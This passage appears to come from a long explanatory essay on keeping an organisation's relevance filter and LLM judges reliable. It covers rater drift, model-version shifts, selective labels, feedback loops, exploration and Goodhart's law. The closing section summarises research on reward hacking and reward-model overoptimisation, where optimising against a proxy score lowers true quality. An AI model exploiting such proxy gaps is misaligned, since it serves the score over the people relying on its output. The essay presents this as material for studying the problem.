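Learning and slippage probably both happen in any organisation, so the institute has to decide case by case which one explains a change. One test is to ask the rater to state the new rule, then show it to colleagues who have not been rating the same items. The change is probably learning if they agree with the rule, and more likely slippage if nobody can say what has changed. Telling staff to be consistent with their past ratings would not help. One EvalGen participant twice marked an answer down only to match earlier votes, which made the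 votes more consistent but less accurate.

Criteria drift tends to produce reversals with a common theme, such as annexes, whereas a change in strictness affects borderline items of every kind. A common theme also makes the affected ratings manageable to correct, provided that rubric versions are dated and numbered and each rating is stored with the version in force. Suppose that under version 4 of the institute's rubric, raters accept annexes that contain new figures. If 60 of the past year's 2,500 ratings concern annexes, someone can find those 60 and re-rate them in about three hours. Without version numbers, the institute would have to guess which ratings followed which rule.

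Some of the drift can also happen before it does any harm. One participant thought EvalGen should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria, and the institute could have its raters do the same before it approves a new rubric.

### The mix of items

Acceptance can fall sharply even when neither the raters nor the filter has changed, because fewer of the incoming items are relevant. For the same reason, a high score from The Unjournal's filter would mean less in a raw feed than among suggested papers. For example, a filter cruder than the institute's might shortlist 80 per cent of relevant items and 10 per cent of the rest. If the number of relevant items among each day's 400 falls from 80 in a busy month to 20 in a quiet one, the relevant share of the shortlist falls from about 67 per cent to 30 per cent.

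| | Busy month | Quiet month |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant items arriving | 80 | 20 |
| Relevant items shortlisted | 64 | 16 |
| Other items shortlisted | 32 | 38 |
| Total shortlist | 96 | 54 |
| Share of shortlist that is relevant | 67% | 30% |

The filter's recall is 80 per cent in both months, but staff would see the shortlist go from mostly useful to mostly useless, and they might reasonably conclude that the filter had broken. Raising the cut-off might restore the old precision, but it would also exclude some of the few relevant items still arriving.

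The odds that an item is relevant are the number of relevant items divided by the number of irrelevant ones. This filter is eight times as likely to shortlist a relevant item as an irrelevant one, so being shortlisted multiplies an item's odds by eight. In the busy month the odds rise from 0.25 to 2, which is a probability of 67 per cent. In the quiet month they rise from about 0.053 to 0.42, which is a probability of 30 per cent.

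The institute can therefore shift its calibration curve without refitting it. In the logistic formula, *a* sets the level of the curve and *b* its steepness. If only the mix has changed, *b* stays the same and *a* changes by this amount:

ln(new odds ÷ old odds) = ln(0.053 ÷ 0.25) ≈ −1.56

An item with a 70 per cent chance of being relevant in the busy month has a 33 per cent chance in the quiet one, even though its text and score are the same.

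To make this adjustment, the institute needs to know how many relevant items are arriving, which it can estimate from the length of the shortlist without new ratings. If R of the 400 items are relevant, this filter shortlists 0.8 × R + 0.1 × (400 − R) items on average, or 40 + 0.7 × R. A shortlist of 54 therefore suggests 20 relevant items. On any one day the estimate could easily be wrong by ten, so a monthly average is much more reliable.

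This works only if the filter's 80 and 10 per cent rates still hold. They won't if the new items differ in kind, for example if many are press releases that use the vocabulary of drone regulation to sell drones. The shortlist would get longer, and the formula would wrongly show a rise in relevant items. In that case someone has to read a random sample of everything that came in.

Changes in the mix can also cause threshold priming. Staff read more poor items in the quiet month, which may make them rate the other items more generously, so acceptance could fall by less than the table predicts.

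### The world the items describe

A rating can be right when someone gives it and wrong a month later, even though the item and the rubric have not changed. For example, if a minister announces a ban on drones near schools, an article on how to enforce such bans immediately goes from marginal to essential.

TREC-COVID, a project that tested search systems on pandemic research, had to deal with this quickly. In *TREC-COVID*, Voorhees, Alam and colleagues (2020) describe the project's first weeks. Each round used the latest release of a collection that grew from 51,000 papers on 10 April 2020 to 60,000 on 1 May. Medical students and professional indexers judged whether the papers the systems found were relevant to questions such as whether certain blood-pressure drugs increased the risk from the virus.

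Some of the papers changed after people had judged them. By 1 May, 1,041 of those in the first release had a different title, abstract or text. Most of the edits were trivial, but 284 papers had gained an abstract or full text. Assessors judged the changed papers again.

The assessors' knowledge also changed as they followed the medical news. Some indicated that they might have judged earlier papers differently given what they had since learned. Voorhees and colleagues think this effect is hard to measure, and their evidence for it is anecdotal. The project did not ask assessors to revise judgements in light of new knowledge. It labelled every judgement with its round, so users can treat it as made at that time.

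Search terms for the virus changed from early phrases such as "Wuhan virus" to "2019-nCoV" and then "COVID-19". A classifier trained on the first month's words could have given lower scores to later papers on the same subject.

Lawyers who review documents call this kind of change concept drift. Ralph Losey, a lawyer who writes about document review, says it happens because reviewers' idea of relevance changes as they apply it to particular documents, and because the case changes through new evidence, agreements between the parties and court orders. The first cause is criteria drift. The second is easier to manage, because a court order has a date and reviewers can recheck the documents they judged before it.

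At the institute, a change in the world would probably show up as a sudden shift on one subject that affects all the raters at once. Dated ratings make it possible to give older ones less weight, for example with a half-life:

weight = 0.5^(age ÷ half-life)

With a half-life of six months, a year-old rating counts a quarter as much as a new one. But this leaves less data for tuning the filter. If a subject gets 200 ratings a year, all its past ratings together never count for more than about 144 new ones, or about 72 with a half-life of three months.

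Discounting all older ratings at the same rate would waste good evidence. A minister's announcement about drones doesn't make staff's earlier ratings of medical-device rulings less reliable, so it would be better to discount older drone ratings quickly after the announcement and leave the rest alone. Discounting is also the wrong fix if staff have started rating too harshly, because it gives the most weight to the most recent ratings, which are the harshest.

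### The model or the prompt

The meaning of a score can change abruptly when an organisation updates the model that assigns it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that when Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 as a judge of proposals, with the same prompt and threshold, 59 per cent of the proposals that had been in the top 30 per cent dropped out. Picking the new top 30 per cent at random would have replaced 70 per cent of them on average, only 11 percentage points more.

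The new version gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score. At most 7 per cent can have scored higher, so at least 23 of every 30 selected proposals had that score. Something other than the score, such as the order of a list, must have decided which of the tied proposals were selected, and no calibration curve can separate them.

That is one swap with one family of models, and other upgrades do less damage. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that mark essays, found that upgrading to a newer model in the same family shifted scores by up to 13 per cent of the scale. On the institute's scale, a shift of that size could lower an item's score from 0.75 to 0.62 and remove it from the shortlist. Judges are usually tested by how well their scores correlate with people's, which can miss such a shift. Two of the models in the audit correlated equally well with human scores but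 differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays.

The first precaution is to pin the version by specifying an exact model in the software's settings, so that the provider can't substitute a newer one unnoticed. Pinning is only a temporary fix, since providers retire old models. During the essay audit, a provider restricted access to one of the versions under test. The institute should therefore run the old and new versions side by side while it still has access to both.

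#### When a better rubric makes a worse judge

The institute's own staff can cause the same kind of drift by editing the rubric. *When Rubrics Backfire*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, examines edits that look like natural refinements and leave the criteria intact. The edited rubrics passed standard validation and kept their benchmark scores, but accuracy fell by up to 27.9 per cent in the domains where the judges were meant to work. Many edits presumably do far less harm. Other models trained on the judges' preferences also picked up the bias. At Dropbox, a bad edit to the judge's rubric could affect the ranker in the same way.

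An overall figure can hide such a fall because the items that matter are a small part of the test. Suppose the institute checks a new rubric on 300 items that staff have already rated:

| Test items | Number | Judge correct, old rubric | Judge correct, new rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| News and articles | 285 | 228 (80%) | 232 (81%) |
| Court rulings | 15 | 12 (80%) | 8 (53%) |
| All items | 300 | 240 (80%) | 240 (80%) |

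The judge now gets nearly half of the court rulings wrong under the new rubric, which otherwise looks harmless. That is four more mistakes than before on 15 rulings, which could be luck. To be reasonably sure, the institute would need perhaps fifty rulings in its test set, so it would have to choose test items by type instead of taking whatever arrives.

*Dear Algo* (2026) points out that a validation result applies only to the combination of model version, prompt, rubric, scale, threshold and generation settings that was tested. For example, a judge validated at a threshold of 0.7 has not been validated at 0.6. When any part changes, someone needs to repeat at least a short version of the test.

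### Telling a changed rater from changed content

Anchor items are a fixed set of items that people re-rate at intervals, so any change in the ratings can't come from a change in the items. Scholer and colleagues suggested something similar for TREC, slipping duplicate documents into the assessors' work. The institute could choose 40 old items across its main subjects and have the same staff re-rate them every three months, in random order and without seeing their earlier answers. At a few seconds per item, each round would take less than ten minutes. The filter would also rescore the same 40 items.

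Half of the anchors should be items that staff originally accepted and half items they rejected, with plenty of borderline cases. If all 40 had been accepted, any changed rating would be a rejection, so ordinary inconsistency would look like growing strictness. The institute also has to keep the anchors out of its training data and prompts, because a filter that has learned the answers will still get them right after it has become worse at rating other items.

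The two sets of results together narrow down the cause:

| Staff ratings of anchors | Filter's scores for anchors | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The mix of new items |
| Unchanged | Changed | The model or the prompt |
| Harsher or kinder on every subject | Unchanged | How strictly staff rate |
| Reversed on items that share a feature | Unchanged | What staff think counts |
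| Changed on one subject after a known event | Unchanged | The world |

A ranker that retrains every week on staff ratings complicates this, because its scores will follow the staff's drift and both columns will change. Keeping a frozen copy of January's ranker avoids the problem. The copy's scoring stays the same, so if it gives high scores to fewer new items in September than it did in January, the supply must have changed.

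Some staff ratings will change at every check, so the institute should look at the direction of the changes. Suppose staff accepted 20 of the 40 anchors in January. If they accept 19 in September, after switching three to reject and two to accept, the difference is just noise. If they accept 13, after switching eight to reject and one to accept, it probably isn't. If each of those nine changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that lopsided would happen only about 4 per cent of the time.

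Fewer anchors may be enough to catch a change in an LLM judge. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, a set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts between versions. Scoring the same essays with both versions removes the differences between essays, which could otherwise hide a small shift. If the scores of individual items typically change by 0.08 between versions, the average change over 20 items has a margin of error of about 0.04. Working out a correction takes more anchors, and the same paper recommends between 30 and 100 essays with human scores.

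The institute can test whether its quarterly check detects drift before relying on it. *Who Drifted* (2026), which studies how to tell whether a judge or the system under test has changed, creates drift on purpose. One method is to substitute a smaller model as the judge. Another is to keep the same model but prompt it to be strict, including an instruction to pick the lower of two adjacent scores when either could apply. Scoring the institute's anchors with a similarly harsh prompt would show whether the check can detect the change.

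A change in the acceptance rate often has more than one cause. Suppose staff accepted 60 per cent of the shortlist in January and 45 per cent in September. They could re-rate a random 100 items from January's shortlist. If they now accept 50 of them, about 10 points of the 15-point fall come from a change in the staff's judgement and 5 from a change in what the filter sends. With only 100 items, differences smaller than about 10 points are not worth acting on.

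Staff may also reject old items simply because they are old. It helps to ask two questions about each: "Would this have been worth reading when it arrived?" and "Would it be worth reading if it arrived today?" If staff accepted an item in January and now answer no to both, their standard or criteria have probably changed. If they answer yes to the first and no to the second, circumstances have probably changed instead. The first answer will never be entirely free of hindsight, so it is best to ask soon after a change, while staff still remember what they knew before it.

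## Ratings exist only for what was shown

The policy institute's staff rate only the items that appear in the morning email. If the filter overrates press releases, staff will reject them and their scores will fall. But if it underrates annexes, the annexes never reach the email, so nobody rates them and the ratings contain no sign of the mistake.

Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, in which an organisation learns the outcomes only of the cases it accepted. *The Selective Labels Problem*, the 2017 paper that introduced the term, uses bail as an example. A court can find out whether a defendant will return for a hearing only if the judge releases them.

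In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls encountering this problem while advising a company that made small loans. If a loan officer had approved a loan that an AI system would have refused, the company could check its records to see whether the borrower had repaid. It had no repayment record for loans that the system would have approved but the officer had refused, because those loans were never made.

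The institute faces the same difficulty when it compares two versions of its filter. Suppose a new version picks ten items. Seven of them were in the old version's email, and staff accepted six of those. The other three have no ratings, so the new version's precision could be anywhere from 60 per cent, if all three are bad, to 90 per cent, if all three are good.

Here, though, someone can settle the matter by reading three items. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that exist but are hidden from labels that are created only when a case is accepted. Nobody can learn whether a refused loan would have been repaid, but someone at the institute can still read an article that the filter rejected and supply the missing rating in a few minutes.

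### How a good topic disappears

Suppose the institute follows 50 topics, and items on each of them deserve to be accepted 60 per cent of the time. The filter shows staff five items on each topic, then drops any topic with an acceptance rate below 30 per cent. A topic is therefore dropped if staff accept none or only one of its first five items. The chance of that is:

0.4⁵ + 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ = 0.010 + 0.077 = 0.087, or 8.7 per cent

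So the filter drops about four of the 50 topics through bad luck. It shows no more items on them, so no later rating can bring them back. If it applied the same rule again after seven items, it would drop nearly two more.

If the day's 20 relevant items are spread evenly over the 50 topics, the institute is now missing between one and two of them a day, or more than 400 a year. The acceptance rate doesn't reflect this loss because it covers only the items staff see, and they still accept about 60 per cent of those. The surviving topics averaged 64 per cent for their first five items, which overstates their true acceptance rate.

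Lucky early ratings mislead the filter only for a while. A poor topic that deserves 20 per cent acceptance has a 26 per cent chance of surviving its first five items, but the filter then shows more items on it and staff reject most of them. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, calls this asymmetry the hot stove effect. People try again what they overrate, and so correct the error, but they avoid what they underrate, so that error persists.

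Denrell proves that the bias remains even if a low estimate leads only to fewer trials, not to none. That is closer to how a real ranker behaves, since it usually marks a topic down without banning it. Suppose individual star ratings typically differ from a topic's true average by about 1.2. After five ratings, the topics that have been unlucky are on average 0.43 stars too low, and the lucky ones are too high by the same amount. If the lucky topics get 50 more ratings, their error shrinks to 0.04 stars. What happens to the unlucky ones depends on how many more ratings they get:

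| Further ratings | Average shortfall remaining |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 stars |
| 5 | 0.21 stars |
| 20 | 0.09 stars |
| 50 | 0.04 stars |

Even five more ratings would halve the error, so a small flow of items on unpopular topics does a lot of good.

### Why retraining doesn't help

Retraining the filter more often won't recover a lost topic, because the new ratings come from the same narrow selection. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, give an example that is easy to adapt to the institute. Suppose nine-tenths of items are annexes, one-tenth are articles, and all deserve to be accepted. The model's only adjustable number is its preference for articles over annexes, which can't go below zero.

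If staff rated every item, training would set that preference to zero. But if the preference starts even slightly above zero, staff see only articles. They accept every one, so retraining raises the preference to the highest value allowed, even though neither the staff's tastes nor the supply of items has changed.

This deliberately extreme case, with its very crude model, shows that the error has no natural limit, but not how large it usually is. The problem is milder in continuous active learning, where reviewers eventually reach the harder documents. Even there, Molinari, Esuli and Sebastiani (2023) point out in *Improved risk minimization algorithms for technology-assisted review* that documents chosen for their high scores are a biased sample, and that a classifier trained on them may do worse on the rest.

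### Simulated feedback loops

Outside researchers can rarely experiment on a commercial recommender for years, so much of the evidence on longer-term effects comes from simulations. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users choosing from a growing stock of items. When they trained a recommender only once, users' choices became slightly more alike, then returned to the level of similarity that would have suited them best. When they retrained it at every step on all past choices, users' choices became more alike than that level, and users got no more benefit from them. The users who benefited least tended to be those whose choices had become most like other people's.

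*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) studies a single user whose tastes change with exposure. The user's interest in an item rises a little with every click and falls whenever they see the item and ignore it. A loop is degenerate if the user's interests can drift without limit from where they started. In a simulation with 100 items, shown five at a time, every selection method except random quickly narrowed to five items.

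More accurate predictions sped up this narrowing. *When Algorithms Mirror Minds* (2025), which models users' biases and social networks, also found that greater accuracy made echo chambers worse, while offering more items and categories made them milder. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, adding a little random noise to a perfectly accurate recommender also sped up the narrowing, because the noise led it even sooner to items that reinforced the user's interest. The best remedies were continuous random exploration and a steady supply of new items.

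More recent studies disagree about whether recommenders narrow what each person consumes. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found that the loop made individuals' purchases more varied while concentrating total demand on fewer products. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, think such findings come from looking only at the end of a simulation. They used real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records to simulate two years of monthly retraining. At the end, Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations listened to more varied music, and some of the Amazon recommenders had a similar but weaker effect. But individual variety fell over time at every level of reliance.

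One of those levels was zero, where users ignored the recommender, so at least some of the narrowing must come from how Barlacchi and colleagues modelled people's own habits. Their advice to look at changes over time is still sound. The institute should compare the range of topics in September's emails with the range in January's, because a single month's acceptance rate can't show that a topic has disappeared.

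#### What carries over to thirty people

The institute already receives 400 new items each day. But Jiang and colleagues' model also applies to categories of item, and the institute's list of topics grows slowly, if at all. Their assumption that exposure changes tastes is less convincing for staff whose work largely determines what they need to read. The lost-topic example doesn't depend on that assumption, because the staff's tastes stay the same in it.

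Growing similarity between users also matters less here, because all thirty staff get the same email. The risk is instead that the only specialist in medical devices loses their topic because few colleagues accept items on it. Chaney et al. and Barlacchi et al. also modelled people's choices, not their ratings. The institute learns more from explicit rejections about the items it shows, but still nothing about those it leaves out.

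A few unlucky ratings can more easily mislead a small organisation. A platform with millions of users can collect thousands of responses to a new topic before its recommender stops showing it, so bad luck averages out. The institute might collect only five ratings in a month.

Staff also find items through other sources, such as newspapers and colleagues, and a button for reporting "the filter missed this" would feed some of those items back into the tuning. The button would take little effort to add and would be worth having, but it can only catch items that somebody found without the filter, which are the ones the institute was least likely to miss.

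### Showing items the filter doubts

Exploration means showing some items to learn about them, even though others have higher scores. The institute could reserve one of the ten places in its email for this. What staff would find there depends on where the items come from:

| Source of the exploratory item | Chance it is relevant | Average wait for a relevant one |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted but not in the email | 40% | 2.5 days |
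| Scores from 0.4 to 0.7 | 11% | 9 days |
| Scores below 0.4 | 0.3% | 340 days |

Picking at random from everything would mostly produce items from the bottom row, so it makes more sense to favour items the filter has little evidence about. One way is to rank topics by their upper confidence bound, the highest acceptance rate that their ratings plausibly allow. If staff have accepted one of five items on a topic, its true rate could be as high as 62 per cent. If they have accepted 20 out of 100, it is unlikely to be above 29 per cent. Both topics have an observed rate of 20 per cent, but only the one with five ratings is worth testing further.

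Recovering the four good topics means retesting the poor ones dropped with them. Suppose the institute also started with 50 poor topics with a true acceptance rate of 10 per cent. The filter will have dropped about 46 of these, and it can't distinguish them from the good ones. Showing five more items on each of the 50 dropped topics would take 250 places in the email, or a full working year at one a day. Nearly nine in ten of the good topics would then rise back above 30 per cent acceptance.

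The institute can do this much faster by sending each person a different exploratory item. Thirty people would cover 250 items in nine working days, each reading only one a day. A single rating per item is noisy, but the purpose is to judge topics, not individual items.

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, estimated how much exploration lowered the hiring rate among applicants picked for interview at a large American company. They compared the company's recruiters with two models trained on past hiring. One model always picked the applicants with the best predicted chance of being hired, while the other explored by using upper confidence bounds. They estimated that 32 per cent of the first model's picks and 27 per cent of the second's would have been hired, compared with 10 per cent of the recruiters' picks.

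The exploring model therefore scored about five percentage points lower, although the gap had closed by the end of the 16 months. Black or Hispanic applicants made up 24 per cent of those it picked for interview, compared with 4 per cent for the other model. In a further simulation, Li and colleagues made applicants from one group steadily better. Both models eventually raised their estimates for that group, but the one that didn't explore took much longer because it rarely picked anyone from it. The institute would have the same delay if a regulator whose reports used to be useless began to publish good ones.

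These are estimates from one company's records, and the company didn't use either model to choose anyone. A bad interview is also a much bigger loss than a bad article, so the institute can explore more freely.

### Weighting ratings by exposure

Exploration produces a few ratings of items that the filter would normally hide, but they are easily swamped by ratings of its favourites. The standard correction gives each rating a weight:

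weight = 1 / chance that the item had of being shown

Suppose the nine highest-scoring items always go into the email, and each of the thirty staff also gets a different item drawn at random from the other 391:

| Item | Chance of being shown | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One of the top nine | 1 | 1 |
| One of the other 391 | 30/391 | 13 |

If staff accept eight of the top nine and one of the thirty random items, the estimated number of relevant items that day is 8 × 1 + 1 × 13 = 21. The true figure is 20. When the institute retrains its ranker, the accepted random item also counts thirteen times as much as an item from the top nine.

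However, the estimate is noisy. It would have been 8 with no accepted random items and 34 with two, so only averages over several weeks are useful. If the institute drew one random item a day for everyone, that item's weight would be 391, and a single accidental click could distort the training data.

In Chaney and colleagues' early simulation tests, weighting made users better off and their choices less alike. They advise recording what the system recommended as well as how people responded. The institute should also record each item's chance of being shown, which is hard to reconstruct later.

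Weighting can't help with items that had no chance of being shown, since their weight would be one divided by zero. This seriously limits what the institute can do with last year's ratings, because it always sent the top ten. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections for biased samples often fail with selective labels, even when the records contain everything that influenced the decisions.

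Hidden selection also distorts the recorded chances of each item being shown, for example when an assistant quietly removes dull-looking items before the email goes out. Li and colleagues, who used weighting for their hiring estimates, checked for both problems. Every applicant their models picked had some chance of being chosen by a recruiter, and they found no sign that recruiters were using useful information missing from the records.

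### Auditing what the filter rejected

An audit sample is a random draw of items, including some the filter rejected, that people rate to estimate what the filter misses. Suppose staff read 300 rejected items and find none relevant. If 1 per cent of rejected items were relevant, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The institute can therefore be 95 per cent confident that less than about 1 per cent of rejected items are relevant.

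If 1 per cent of rejected items are relevant, the filter misses 100 relevant items in every 10,000 it rejects. The institute's filter rejects 375 items a day, so it takes about 27 working days to reject 10,000, and in that time it shortlists about 400 relevant items. It could therefore be missing a fifth of all relevant items even if the audit found none. To rule out missing more than a twentieth, staff would have to read about 1,400 rejected items without finding a relevant one, which would take some 70 hours.

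In fact the filter misses five relevant items a day, so a sample of 300 would turn up about four. From those, the institute would estimate between 2 and 13 misses a day, a wide range. The four items may be more useful than the estimate, because someone can read them and see whether they have anything in common. If three are annexes, the institute knows to explore annexes.

Small samples are especially likely to overlook a cluster of similar items. *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) discusses a TREC exercise whose organisers counted unjudged documents as irrelevant. One team suspected that this had lowered its score. To check, Cormack read five judged and five unjudged documents from the team's top results on each of 34 topics, without knowing which were which. He found 79 per cent of the judged documents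 relevant, but only 10 per cent of the unjudged ones.

The team's missing judgements therefore made little difference to its ranking. But Grossman and colleagues note a possible gap on one topic, where assessors had found 38 relevant documents. A separate audit of 50 documents could have missed another 38 if they were unlike the ones already found. They think some such documents would have turned up on the other topics if this were common. The institute's lost topics are this kind of cluster, which is a reason to sample some items from every topic as well as at random.

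Valdrighi and colleagues suggest including unrated items in training by assuming the worst about each one, within a known range for its chance of being relevant. In a simulated lending problem, this did nearly as well as training with every outcome known. Narrower ranges guarantee a closer match. An audit could supply such ranges, but the institute would need one for each kind of item, because even if only 1 per cent of rejected items were good overall, most of those on a particular topic could be.

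### The cost to staff

A reasonable objection to exploration is that it wastes staff time and teaches people to ignore the email. If thirty people each spend three minutes a day on one exploratory item, the total is an hour and a half a day, or about 94 hours a quarter. That is a lot of time for an organisation this size to spend on mostly irrelevant items.

Once a week would be enough, and would take about 20 hours a quarter. It would produce 390 ratings, more than the 250 needed to retest all the dropped topics. An audit of 300 rejected items takes another 15 hours, or half an hour per person, and doesn't have to go through the email.

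The risk to people's attention is harder to estimate. On a day with an exploratory item, the email would contain about eight relevant items instead of nine, which seems unlikely to make many people stop reading. They might if half the email were exploratory. Putting the item last, with a note such as "The filter is unsure about this one", would make it look less like a mistake. The note might affect how people rate the item, so audit items should go out without one.

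The institute can test the objection by including exploratory items in the email for half its staff for two months and comparing how often each half opens it. If the half that gets these items opens the email noticeably less, the institute can drop them and rely on the audit, which still finds missed items but takes longer to revive a lost topic.

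## Proxy relevance: when the filter learns what earns good ratings

Proxy relevance would remain a problem even if the policy institute's staff rated all 400 items every day. No topic could then disappear for lack of ratings, but the filter would still learn to predict ratings instead of usefulness for the underlying goal.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference between an output's true value and its score the "proxy gap". Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a gap that is the same for every item does no harm, because the order stays right. So if a filter would still rank a less useful item above a more useful one after learning to predict staff ratings perfectly, it has a problem that more ratings of the same kind can't fix.

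| Problem | Example | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy ratings | A tired reader rejects a good ruling | More ratings of similar items |
| Calibration drift | Staff become stricter between January and September | Re-rating old items or refitting the scores |
| Personalisation | The medical-device specialist gets rulings that her colleagues don't need | Nothing, because her needs really are different |
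| Proxy relevance | Staff reliably prefer articles that agree with them | Evidence of usefulness from outside the ratings |

Personalisation turns into proxy relevance if the filter learns that the specialist likes short articles and stops sending her the long rulings she needs.

### The argument and its premises

The argument that this will happen has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Ratings track the underlying goal imperfectly.
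2. The filter favours whatever predicts ratings.
3. Selection is strongest where the prediction and the goal differ most.
4. So the selected items disappoint.

Proxy relevance is a version of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975 he observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it", as *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes him.

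The first premise is hard to dispute. The Dutch clinicians, for example, often accepted papers for being interesting. The institute doesn't know how large the gap is between its own ratings and eventual usefulness, because it has ratings for thousands of items but has recorded the eventual usefulness of almost none.

The second premise is true by design, but it partly helps the filter. A ranker can learn from an article's length, source, tone and conclusion, but not from a reader's bad mood, because the mood doesn't appear in the text. Wang and colleagues use the term "survivor features" for superficial traits that still influence the score after a complicated judgement is reduced to a single number. Training therefore removes much of the random error in ratings and keeps the preferences that raters share.

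The third premise is too strong as stated. An item can score highly because it is good or because the filter overrates it, so overrated items are overrepresented at the top. But this happens only if the errors vary from item to item and are large enough to change which items reach the top. A filter that slightly overrates the worst items, for example, will still rank them too low to be shown.

In the conclusion, "disappoint" means that the selected items are less useful than their scores suggest, though they may still be far more useful than a random selection.

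### The simplest case

In this example, each of the day's 400 items has a true value and a score, which is the true value plus an error. The true value and the error are independent and normally distributed, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of one unit.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for what to expect from an item with a known score:

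expected value = score × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error)

With equal spreads this is half the score. The table shows what happens as the institute selects fewer items.

| Items selected | Average score | Average true value | Average true value if staff could see it and choose by it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.80 | 0.90 | 1.27 |
| 25 | 2.78 | 1.39 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 3.31 | 1.65 | 2.34 |
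| 1 | 4.20 | 2.10 | 2.97 |

The ten items in the morning email have an average score of 3.3 and an average true value of 1.65. A perfect filter would have averaged a true value of 2.34, and a random choice 0. Half of the average score is luck, but the filter still delivers about 70 per cent of the true value that a perfect filter would.

Stricter selection increases both the true value and the disappointment. In this case, the institute has no reason to select less strictly. It only has to discount the scores, and because the discount is the same for every item, the order doesn't change. A more accurate filter would help more. Halving the typical error would raise the email's average value to 2.09.

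### Errors that staff share

Errors in staff ratings probably depend on what an article is like. Suppose staff agree with the conclusions of half the incoming items, and their agreement adds 1 to an item's score but nothing to its value. The rest of the example stays the same.

About 85 per cent of the items in the email now agree with the staff, although agreeing items are no better than the others. The average true value falls only slightly, from 1.65 to 1.57, so anyone who watched just the average quality would probably miss the change. The few disagreeing items that get in are worth 1.95 on average, compared with 1.51 for the agreeing ones, because they had to be better to reach the same score.

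Reducing the random error in predictions of what staff like would improve the email but also narrow it. If the typical random error halves, the average value rises to 1.95, but the share of agreeing items in the email rises to 90 per cent.

The averages also understate the harm to an organisation that wants to miss no evidence, because each item is valued separately. A tenth study supporting a recommendation is usually worth less than the first good study against it.

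Familiar names earn a similar bonus, though some of it may be deserved. If well-known researchers do write better papers on average, only the part of the bonus that exceeds the real difference is an error. A ranker can also go wrong by favouring short texts. Among ordinary articles, shorter ones may well be clearer, but a ranker that learns this from long and medium-length articles could give its highest scores to two-paragraph summaries with no evidence.

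*Embedded Agency* calls this kind of failure extremal, because a pattern that held in the usual range breaks down beyond it. The classification comes from Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), who describe three other mechanisms. The regressional kind is the ordinary noise in the simplest case. In the causal kind, a feature correlates with value but doesn't produce it, so adding the feature doesn't add value. In the adversarial kind, someone manipulates the measure. A filter doesn't alter the articles it scores, so the causal and adversarial kinds matter mainly when authors start writing to score well.

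### Rare, very large errors

A few huge errors can do more damage than many small ones. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a score that equals an item's value plus an independent error, and mentions research papers as one thing people might select with it. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the link between score and value weakens among the top-scoring items, but extremely slowly. If the errors follow a power law, very large errors are much more common. When those errors also have a thicker tail than the values, the link can reverse, so that a higher score goes with a lower value among the top-scoring items.

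For errors of that kind, El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough limit on how selective it is safe to be:

smallest safe fraction = √(1/ρ² − 1)

Here ρ is the correlation between score and value over all items. With a correlation of 0.9, selecting less than about the top half could be counterproductive. With 0.99, the limit is the top 14 per cent. The institute emails 2.5 per cent of its items, which would require a correlation of 0.9997, and no set of staff ratings will come close to that.

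*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if the error is independent of the goal and has a heavy enough tail, and the goal's tail is lighter, the average value of the selected items falls back to that of unselected ones as selection becomes extreme. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this independence assumption and find that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both error and goal have light tails.

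These results mostly concern ever stricter selection, and the institute is only choosing ten items from 400. But a few large errors are enough to ruin a list that short. Suppose the ranker has wrongly learned to favour a phrase that appears in eight press releases a day, and adds 6 to each of their scores. Those releases take eight of the ten places, and the email's average true value falls from 1.65 to about 0.4. Over all 400 items, the correlation between score and value falls only from 0.71 to 0.61, so a check on the overall correlation would show only a slight decline in a filter that had become nearly useless.

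Star ratings stop at five, which limits how much one enthusiastic reader can distort the training data. The cap also keeps the most valuable items from standing out, since an annex that overturns a recommendation may be worth a hundred pleasant articles, but readers can still give it only five stars.

### The overoptimisation curve

In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known measurement of Goodhart's law in AI. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then use it to improve a language model. One method, best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted score. Another, reinforcement learning, changes the language model itself so that it writes higher-scoring answers.

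Collecting enough human judgements to study this would have been expensive, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the human raters. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy models on its verdicts, optimised answers against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score first rose, then fell. For best-of-n it followed this curve:

gold score = d × (α − β × d), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

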